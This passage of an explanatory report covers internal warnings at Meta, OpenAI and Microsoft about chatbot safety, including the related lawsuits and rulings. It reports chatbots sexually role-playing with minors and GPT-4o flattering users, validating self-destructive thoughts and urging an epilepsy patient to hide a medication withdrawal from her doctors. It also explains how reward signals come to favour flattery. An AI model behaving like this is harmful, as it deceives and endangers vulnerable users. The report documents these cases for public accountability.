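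According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. That makes it hard to regard the passages as a simple mistake, although a lawyer who approves 200 pages may not have considered every example. Stone may also be right that a separate policy prohibited sexual role-play between adults and minors. If so, Meta's raters had two contradictory sets of instructions and used the more permissive one for training.

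In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages and that some played sexualised underage characters, according to *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by DZRH News.

### The objections of Meta's safety staff

The later report was about internal messages that Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, had obtained through discovery in a lawsuit against Meta. The messages became public on 26 January 2026, a week before the trial, and showed that Meta's specialists had raised the subject two years earlier.

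Meta released its companion chatbots in early 2024. That January, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not consider it "advisable or defensible" to create and market romantic under-18 characters for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them because such a product "sexualizes minors".

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, seems to have responded differently to two dangers. Sinha and Davis were worried about an adult talking to a fictional minor, while the rules that Reuters published in 2025 concerned a real minor talking to a flirtatious chatbot.

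He apparently agreed with the safety staff about the first. According to a February 2024 message by an employee whose name is concealed in the court papers, he thought adults should not be able to use under-18 characters for romance, and he wanted to keep explicit conversations from "at least younger teens". He also wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" that would let adults have racier conversations about sex, according to the summary of a meeting on 20 February. He preferred to present the policy in terms of choice and non-censorship.

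Meta's leaders seem to have overruled the safety staff on romantic chats with teenagers. Two employees wrote in March 2024 that colleagues were developing romance chatbots that under-18s could use, and that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls. One of them said they had "pushed hard" for a way to let parents turn the feature off, but the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by "Mark". Clegg also considered the company's approach unwise. In an e-mail he asked whether Meta really wanted its products to be known for sexual conversations with teenagers, and predicted a backlash.

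Torrez's office says the messages prove that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Stone accused Torrez of cherry-picking and said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-18 characters for romance. Both sides are partly right, because Zuckerberg appears to have accepted one recommendation and rejected another. But the filing contains no message or memo that he wrote, so its evidence of his views comes entirely from employees' accounts. His reasons for rejecting parental controls do not appear in the published messages either. Sinha, Davis and Clegg did not respond to Reuters's requests for comment.

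If the Journal's April 2025 findings are accurate, Meta did not fully carry out even the recommendation that Zuckerberg accepted. Sinha and Davis had wanted to prevent sexualised underage characters. In January 2026, almost two years after the internal dispute over parental controls, Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions entirely until it could produce a new version.

### The New Mexico ruling

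Torrez had sued Meta in December 2023, before it released the companions, and the case remained mainly about Facebook and Instagram. The trial had two phases. From 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury considered whether Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. It found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and chose the maximum penalty for each:

75,000 × $5,000 = $375,000,000

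Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase in May without a jury. He had to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, which in New Mexico means an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public. On 6 August he ruled that it had and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm, including $420 million for treatment.

He also ordered Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). Meta must also stop adults there from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss a sexualised interaction with a child. The order will last five years, but Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures, according to PBS. Meta has said it will appeal.

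The ruling only partly supports the staff who had objected. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Biedscheid made 79 findings of fact, and only one concerns chatbots. It relies on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, that adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots for sexualised interactions. The finding doesn't address which warnings Meta's leaders had overruled in 2024. The jury's $375 million penalty was for what Meta had told young users about its platforms, not for the chatbot rules.

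Meta will also have difficulty keeping children out of certain conversations, as the order requires, if it cannot tell which users are children. Torrez had asked for much stricter age checks, but Judge Biedscheid concluded that a 1998 federal children's privacy law prevented him from ordering them for young children, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

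Some critics think the ruling goes too far. In *Lessons from New Mexico*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Calvert (2026) argues that states should not use public nuisance law to get judges to redesign services that carry speech. Biedscheid shared some of this concern and refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms, infinite scroll or automatic video play, partly because such orders could violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

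Chatbots raise a different question, because the company's own software writes the answers. Evelyn Douek, who teaches at Stanford Law School, told Reuters in 2025 that a platform producing troubling material is morally and technically different from one letting a user post it, but that the law had not yet settled the matter. If Meta appeals the chatbot order, the judges may have to consider her distinction.

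### Ryan Beiermeister and ChatGPT's "adult mode"

OpenAI's dispute was about a feature it had announced but not released. In October 2025 Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, and the company planned to launch this "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026. He had not told employees beforehand. Some were frustrated, especially because OpenAI had introduced a council of outside advisers on well-being and AI only hours earlier. Altman defended the plan by saying OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world".

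Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, spoke out against adult mode. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026 after a leave of absence, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Wall Street Journal article carried by The Currency. The company told her it was firing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She told the Journal that the accusation was "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that its decision was unrelated to any issue she had raised, according to TechSpot.

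The published facts fit either account. A discrimination complaint may be justified, or sincere but mistaken, and a company may also use one as an excuse to remove a critic. Employers usually keep such investigations confidential, partly to protect the person who complained. It would help to know when the colleague complained, what the investigators found, and how OpenAI treated other executives accused of similar conduct. If the colleague complained before Beiermeister first criticised adult mode, retaliation would be less likely, though managers could still have punished her more harshly because of her views.

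Others at OpenAI shared her opposition. In January the company briefed its council of advisers on adult mode, and they objected unanimously. Sherwood News reports that they were "furious". They argued that erotica written by a chatbot could make users emotionally dependent on it and that minors would find ways around the protections. One adviser, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to launch the feature.

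Employees worried about compulsive use, about users moving towards increasingly extreme material, and about chatbots replacing real relationships. OpenAI was also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking non-consensual scenes and sexual material involving children. A complete ban on sexual content is easier to enforce, because a filter only has to detect that a scene is sexual. Once some scenes are permitted, it also has to determine whether the characters are adults and whether they consent, and a user may reveal a character's age only indirectly or halfway through a long story. OpenAI planned to reduce the risk by launching with text but no erotic images, voice or video.

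In March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch, saying it wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent, according to LiFO. The company said it still believed in treating adults as adults but needed more time to get the feature right. It acknowledged that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the decision, according to The Decoder.

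Later that month OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved adult mode indefinitely. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, linked the decision to a wider shift from side projects to business products. Less than a week earlier, the company had scrapped Sora, its video app. Thubron added that investors had been worried too, at a time when Grok's images were causing xAI serious trouble. On 6 September adult mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article.

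When OpenAI fired Beiermeister, it was still determined to launch adult mode. About two months later it held the feature back, partly because of concerns inside the company. Her side has largely got its way on the product, at least for now, but it is impossible to say how much her objections contributed. Because OpenAI never released adult mode, nobody can test the critics' predictions against how people actually use it.

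OpenAI tightened its rules for minors on 18 August 2026 by introducing ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and applies to every under-18 user the company can detect (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Common Sense Media tested the new version, found failures in five areas, and called it an unacceptable risk, as Bonifacic reported in October (2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Even an improved version couldn't protect a 15-year-old whom the age system takes for an adult.

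### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

The Microsoft case is older and concerns images. Copilot Designer, part of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, generated images from typed requests using technology from OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead who had worked at Microsoft for six years, tested it in his free time, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content*.

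Jones reported violent and sexual images to Microsoft in December 2023. The next month he said that security weaknesses in DALL-E 3 itself made such images easy to create. He also alleged that Microsoft's legal team had blocked his attempts to alert the public, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board of directors and to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law.

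In the letter to Khan, he singled out harmful details that the generator added to innocent requests. If someone typed only "car accident", it might add a sexualised woman to the scene. Windows Central reported that his tests had also produced images of demons about to eat an infant and of Darth Vader standing beside mutilated children. WHDH, a Boston television station, reported that he criticised Microsoft for marketing the tool as safe, including for children. He wrote that he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards, and that the company had refused.

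This fault is harder to block than an obviously sexual request, because a filter that checks what the user types will not flag "car accident". Microsoft would have to inspect each finished picture before showing it, or change the model so that it no longer made the association. Jones suspected that the developers had not cleaned the training images, but he could not establish that from the pictures alone. The underlying generator came from OpenAI, so Microsoft may not have been able to correct the training data itself.

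Microsoft replied that it appreciated Jones's efforts to make its technology safer and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels", according to Fortune (2024). Jones said he had already spent three months trying to get the company to deal with the problem. According to IT Brew (2024), he went public because he had received no response inside Microsoft. Both statements could be true, since an employee can use every official channel without getting a problem fixed.

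Microsoft had added safeguards to stop people from making pornographic deepfakes, which are fake images of real people, shortly before the March letters, so the letters cannot have prompted the change. The safeguards dealt with users who wanted such images and would not necessarily have helped someone who typed an innocent request and got a sexual picture.

Jones still worked at Microsoft when he wrote to Khan, and the company does not appear to have fired him. His pictures came from a 2024 product, so more than two and a half years later they are weak evidence about Microsoft's current image tools. The general problem persisted, as Grok's sexualised images showed in early 2026. But those scandals largely involved users who deliberately altered photographs of real people, whereas Jones worried most about users who received sexualised images without asking for them.

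### What the critics could show

Jones's claim was the easiest to check because anyone with access to Copilot Designer could type the same words and look at the result. CNBC and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* both reported producing similar pictures. Readers didn't have to trust Jones or know how he got along with his managers. But a few images don't show how often the fault occurred, or whether Microsoft had sensible reasons for keeping the tool online while it worked on the problem.

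The Meta messages are better evidence of what happened inside the company. They are dated, several come from named executives, and they show that specialists raised the danger before or around the launch. But the Journal's tests were needed to show what the chatbots actually did, because the messages contain only arguments about what they might do. Torrez also chose which messages to present, and the complete exchanges might make Zuckerberg's decisions look better or worse.

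Beiermeister has less public evidence to support her. OpenAI has not released the complaint against her or the findings of any investigation, and The Decoder's account of the dangers of adult mode relies on what the advisers and other employees said. Their objections make her opposition to the feature look reasonable, but they have no bearing on whether she discriminated against a colleague. An outsider would need to see personnel records and hear from the colleague to decide that, and neither is likely unless the dispute reaches a court.

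## Warnings about flattery, dependence and users in crisis

ChatGPT's adult mode never reached the public, but OpenAI has launched other things that its own staff had doubts about. In April 2025, some testers felt that a new version of ChatGPT was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. In June, employees debated whether to tell the police about a user who had been writing about gun violence. The company decided not to, and the following February the user killed eight people in Canada.

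Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users even when doing so is misleading or against their interests. It is usually just annoying, but someone who is suicidal or deluded may badly need to hear disagreement. OpenAI admits that the April version also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company does not appear to have fired anyone for these warnings, though some employees spoke to The New York Times anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

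### How training rewards flattery

Post-training makes highly rated answers more likely, and people tend to like agreement. Someone who asks whether to quit a job and open a café will often prefer an enthusiastic reply to a list of risks, at least at first. The ratings then favour enthusiasm, even though no engineer chose to reward it. Georgetown Law describes the resulting answers as exploiting quirks in the human evaluators, so that the answers only appear to be better.

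The weights that engineers give to different reward signals can then decide which answer gets the higher reward. In a hypothetical case with two answers to the café question, one signal scores accuracy and safety, and the other predicts whether the user will press the thumbs-up button.

| Answer | Accuracy and safety | Thumbs-up | Total at weights 80/20 | Total at weights 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
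| Honest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

With an 80/20 split, the honest answer ranks first. The flattering answer ranks first once the thumbs-up signal has more than 37.5 per cent of the weight, as it does in a 50/50 split. The answers and their scores on each signal stay the same, so an engineer who checked each signal separately would find nothing wrong with either.

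Further training amplifies the preference. Suppose a model flatters the user in one answer out of five, so that the odds of flattery are 1 to 4, or 0.25. If each round of training multiplies those odds by 1.5, then after five rounds they are

0.25 × 1.5^5 ≈ 1.9

which means that about 65 per cent of the answers are flattering. After ten rounds it is more than 93 per cent. Real training is messier than this, but a slight taste for praise among users can turn into a strong habit in the chatbot.

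### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose the new version. Engineers built many candidates and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

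The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its first published account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a second account, dated 2 May 2025, it gave an early assessment that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

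Before the launch, the evaluations and A/B tests generally looked good, but some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. No launch test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behavior, explicitly discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results rather than the testers' impressions, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

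The decision was easier to defend at the time than it looks now, because only a handful of testers had a vague complaint, while a much larger group of users apparently liked the product. But the A/B test was weak evidence. The new reward signal had trained the model to please users, and the test measured whether users were pleased, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. The testers were applying a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than such a small group would usually get.

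The two published versions of the testers' warning don't quite match. OpenAI says that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but that nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on tests, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the team did this before the launch, as their article implies, OpenAI overruled a specific and correct diagnosis, which is harder to excuse than ignoring a hunch. Perhaps the team discussed the problem on Slack but didn't record it in the formal test results. The dates of the Slack messages would show whether the team identified the problem before the launch.

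OpenAI began releasing the HH update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update, and by about Tuesday users had the previous version back.

The rollback removed the worst of the flattery but left some of it in place. OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced, but Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to give up that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

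OpenAI also changed its launch review. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early trial for some users before certain releases. It also committed to letting doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good, which could have stopped HH. Outsiders can't easily check how the company applies this commitment, because they would need records of launches that OpenAI delayed or cancelled.

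### What staff had noticed earlier

Some OpenAI employees had worried about emotional dependence before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the company was supplying its language model to Replika, an app that let people create AI friends, and many users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others thought it risky to let Replika use the model, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted.

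OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. The critics seem to have won that argument, at least for a time. Krueger, who has since left OpenAI, told the Times that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, remembers it differently. In March 2025 Altman and other executives received a stream of puzzling e-mails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Kwon said these alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". Both accounts may be right, because Krueger had foreseen that vulnerable people would come to rely on a chatbot, and Kwon was talking about a change in how ChatGPT behaved. But OpenAI had already argued about Replika, so it had good reason to look for the problem in its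 own product. Its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

OpenAI had begun to study dependence by then. In the autumn of 2024 its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The new, flirtatious voice mode made no difference, though the researchers had expected it to. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes were those who used ChatGPT the most. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or depressed people may turn to a chatbot more often, but it does raise a problem for a company that treats frequent use as a sign of success.

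In early 2023, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, began tracking more closely how often people used it, a decision he said was controversial inside the company. By the time of HH, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure. This measure does not distinguish satisfied users from emotionally dependent ones. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and looks at return visits because they show that people find ChatGPT useful.

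The pressure to increase use continued after the rollback. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found it cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. A linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Staff who wanted a more reserved chatbot were now arguing against an explicit target, though the target itself may have been harmless, since there are ways to attract users other than flattery.

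### How many users show signs of a crisis

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of the problem in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The estimates cover users active in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million such users, which gives the following numbers of people.

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
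|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them twice. The total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, and 2.96 million, if they don't overlap at all. By March 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If the shares stayed the same, that would mean at least 630,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million with signs of suicidal planning.

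These figures show how many people could suffer if ChatGPT gives bad answers in such conversations, which a sycophantic chatbot is likely to do. They do not show how many people it has harmed, because many users would have been ill or suicidal anyway, and some may have received good advice.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of conversation, reviewed its definitions with outside clinicians, and measured how often such conversations occurred in real use. Rare events are hard to count. For example, if five of 10,000 users show signs of psychosis, a detection system might find four of them and wrongly flag three of the other 9,995. It would then have flagged seven people, or 0.07 per cent of users. Nearly half of those would be false alarms, even though the system was wrong about only 0.03 per cent of healthy users. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and says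 it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It also warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk. They pointed to people prone to delusional thinking, who make up 5 to 15 per cent of the population according to some studies. Among 800 million users, that would be 40 to 120 million people. The two sides are measuring different things, because most people prone to delusions will not show signs of psychosis in any given week. But a chatbot's constant agreement could gradually strengthen a false belief in someone whose messages still look normal, and a count of obvious emergencies would miss that person.

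OpenAI also reported that an October update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, automatic graders found that 92 per cent of the new model's answers met OpenAI's own standard for a good answer, compared with 27 per cent for the previous GPT-5. The company had chosen cases that existing models handled badly, and it cautions in an addendum to GPT-5's safety documentation that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Clinicians who scored answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

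Some outside researchers confirmed that the model had improved. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose lab compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, found GPT-5's advice more specific and better suited to the user's condition. But she said it could not recognise harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI says its latest models stay more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations, even in a test built from hard cases. The MIT researchers also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, but it still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

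### The lawsuits over users' deaths

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him practical instructions shortly before his death in April.

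His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts", according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that, if the harm can be attributed to any cause, Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to it.

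After the Raines sued, OpenAI also acknowledged that its guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations, which is hard to reconcile with this defence. A teenager who breaks the terms of service may bear some responsibility in law, but the terms do not explain why the guardrails worked worse the longer he talked. The parents can't blame everything on the faulty April update, because Adam had been discussing suicide since March, weeks before OpenAI released it. The testers' warning came too late to prevent those conversations, so earlier concerns, such as Krueger's, are more relevant to his case.

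Many more families have sued since. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in August 2025, and a lawsuit claims ChatGPT worsened his mental illness and failed to direct him to professional help. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old boy. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* identifies him as Mathias Habib, from Lebanon. His father says the chatbot led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

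The parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, say that GPT-4o drew up a plan to take her off her seizure medication in about 25 days, without a doctor's approval, and urged her to hide it from her doctors. She died in February 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers point out that OpenAI's Model Spec treats the ban on reproducing copyrighted text as a rule that users cannot override, but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice lower authority. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI knew how to build the guardrail Wan needed and chose not to.

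The comparison is effective, though a firm rule on medicine would be harder to write. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. A chatbot that refused all of them would fail people who have no doctor to ask. OpenAI could have written a narrower rule that barred ChatGPT from planning a user's withdrawal from a prescription drug. If ChatGPT advised a patient to deceive her doctors, that is difficult to defend under any reading of the rules. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after she died and more than nine months after the rollback.

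*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that on 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general, including those of Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska, also announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI, which share lawyers and long identical passages. By 1 December the families in San Francisco were still trying to establish that the law holds a chatbot's developer responsible at all. If the cases reach discovery, OpenAI may have to hand over the test results and messages that would show which executives knew of the warnings about GPT-4o, and when.

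### Tumbler Ridge

In the Canadian case, employees were worried about a user rather than a new model. In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. She had been describing gun violence scenarios. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, and she kept using ChatGPT through a second account.

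On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and took her own life. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shootings, the force confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

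OpenAI said that it refers a user to the police only if there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the company had not identified credible or imminent planning in her conversations. OpenAI also cited respect for her privacy.

Accounts differ on whether employees made the decision themselves or executives overruled them. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2026). The government of British Columbia, which has sued OpenAI and Altman, alleges that the reviewers who read the conversations found a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but that OpenAI's leaders refused. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* adds that the leaders allegedly cited a "higher threshold".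 Other plaintiffs say two reviewers recommended telling the police. Perhaps two of the dozen or so employees argued for a referral and lost, which would make both accounts partly accurate.

OpenAI changed its policy soon after the shooting became news. By 26 February 2026 it was saying that it would have passed the messages to the police under its revised rules, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). It also promised the Canadian government further steps. In April Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

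After mediation failed, Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away, and 30 new lawsuits followed in early September, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own case on 21 September. It claims that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the shootings, and it wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The claim about the call is hard to prove because nobody knows what the police would have found or done eight months before the attack.

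OpenAI has asked the federal court in San Francisco to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. Its lawyers argue that conversations with a chatbot are protected speech, and that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product that can be defective, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). They add that Van Rootselaar's average use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three starting in November 2025, and that none of her 10,000-plus messages mentioned the school. These points may weaken the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. They matter less to the question of June 2025, because a threat can be credible before anyone has chosen a target.

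Outsiders can't judge how alarming the messages were. OpenAI wants the full record to stay sealed and says publishing it could damage the RCMP's investigation. The province and the school district reply that sealing it would hide more than 4,000 pages, and propose blacking out only the sensitive parts. Dow Jones, which publishes the Journal, has asked the court to open the records. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has scheduled a hearing for 17 December 2026 on that request and on OpenAI's motion to move the litigation to British Columbia.

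### Was privacy a good reason not to call the police?

People write about violence for many harmless reasons, such as planning a novel, playing a game or describing revenge they will never take. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an automatic filter flags 10,000 accounts in a year and that ten of their owners would attack someone. A company that reported all of them would send the police to 9,990 people who would not have attacked anyone. Some of those visits could go wrong, especially with a frightened or mentally ill person. Other users might stop confiding in the chatbot when it could have directed them to help.

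But reviewers can greatly reduce those numbers. If they read the 10,000 conversations and select 100, including those of eight of the ten real attackers, the police make 92 unnecessary visits and have a chance to stop eight attacks. The unnecessary visits are still a serious burden on 92 people, though many would think them justified. Van Rootselaar's case had already reached human reviewers. If they recommended a referral, as the plaintiffs allege, the argument against reporting everybody who writes about violence is a weak argument against reporting her.

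Privacy is a stronger argument against scanning conversations than against reporting them to the police. A legal column in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, *ChatGPT ar trebui să citească și să analizeze conversațiile referitoare la violență*, notes that the province's position implies that an AI company should monitor all its users' conversations for possible dangers. That is troubling, but OpenAI was already scanning for abuse in 2025, and its staff had read these messages. The only further intrusion would have been giving the police a name and some text. OpenAI's privacy policy for Canadian users allowed but did not require the company to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public.

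The law does not clearly require it either. The husband of one victim argues that OpenAI had the kind of duty that California imposes on psychotherapists, who must act when a patient makes a credible threat against others. OpenAI answers that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). The company has a point, since a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions before breaking confidence, while a reviewer has only a transcript. But because the reviewer cannot ask questions, they have more reason to pass a credible threat to someone who can.

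The weakest part of OpenAI's rule was probably the word "imminent". Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the system flagged her account, so a reviewer who decided in June 2025 that no attack was imminent may have been correct. Requiring imminence makes sense for an emergency call, when officers have to break down a door, but less sense for a warning that gives the police months to check whether a teenager has access to guns.

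## Warnings about wrong answers, mishandled data and shortened testing

After closing Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, OpenAI had eight months in which it could still have called the police. People who test a new chatbot usually have far less time, because their employer has often chosen the release date before they start. Some staff at Google and OpenAI, and some contract workers who rate answers against a timer, have said afterwards that they didn't have time to do the work properly. Schools in Los Angeles launched a chatbot on a timetable that experts later called too ambitious, and a former engineer at the supplier warned about children's data.

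### What testers lose when time is short

In each round of chatbot testing, testers find a fault, engineers try to fix it, and the testers check that the fix worked and broke nothing else. If a round takes five days, a team can complete about 36 rounds in six months but only one in a week. A week may therefore be enough time to find a serious fault but not to fix it, leaving launch reviewers to choose between delaying the launch and releasing a chatbot with a known danger.

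A short test also misses rare faults, but the extra risk depends on how rare they are. Suppose testers hold 200 conversations a day with a chatbot. They would complete 1,400 in a week and 6,000 in 30 days.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance of missing it in a week | Chance of missing it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 conversations | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 conversations | 25% | 0.2% |
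| 1 in 1,000,000 conversations | 99.9% | 99.4% |

If a company releases a chatbot after a week of testing and a one-in-a-thousand fault then embarrasses it, another three weeks of testing would almost certainly have caught the fault. But a month of testing would probably still have missed a one-in-a-million fault, so critics who blame that kind of fault on rushed testing are likely to be wrong.

More testing time also doesn't help if no test covers the fault. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, and repeating its other tests for another month would hardly have helped. The best evidence that haste caused a public failure would be a relevant test that the team had planned and then dropped.

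### Google's launch of Bard

Google was cautious about releasing a chatbot until OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's leaders declared a "code red" that December and opened Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, to the public the following March. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Insurance Journal, describes the months in between, drawing on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

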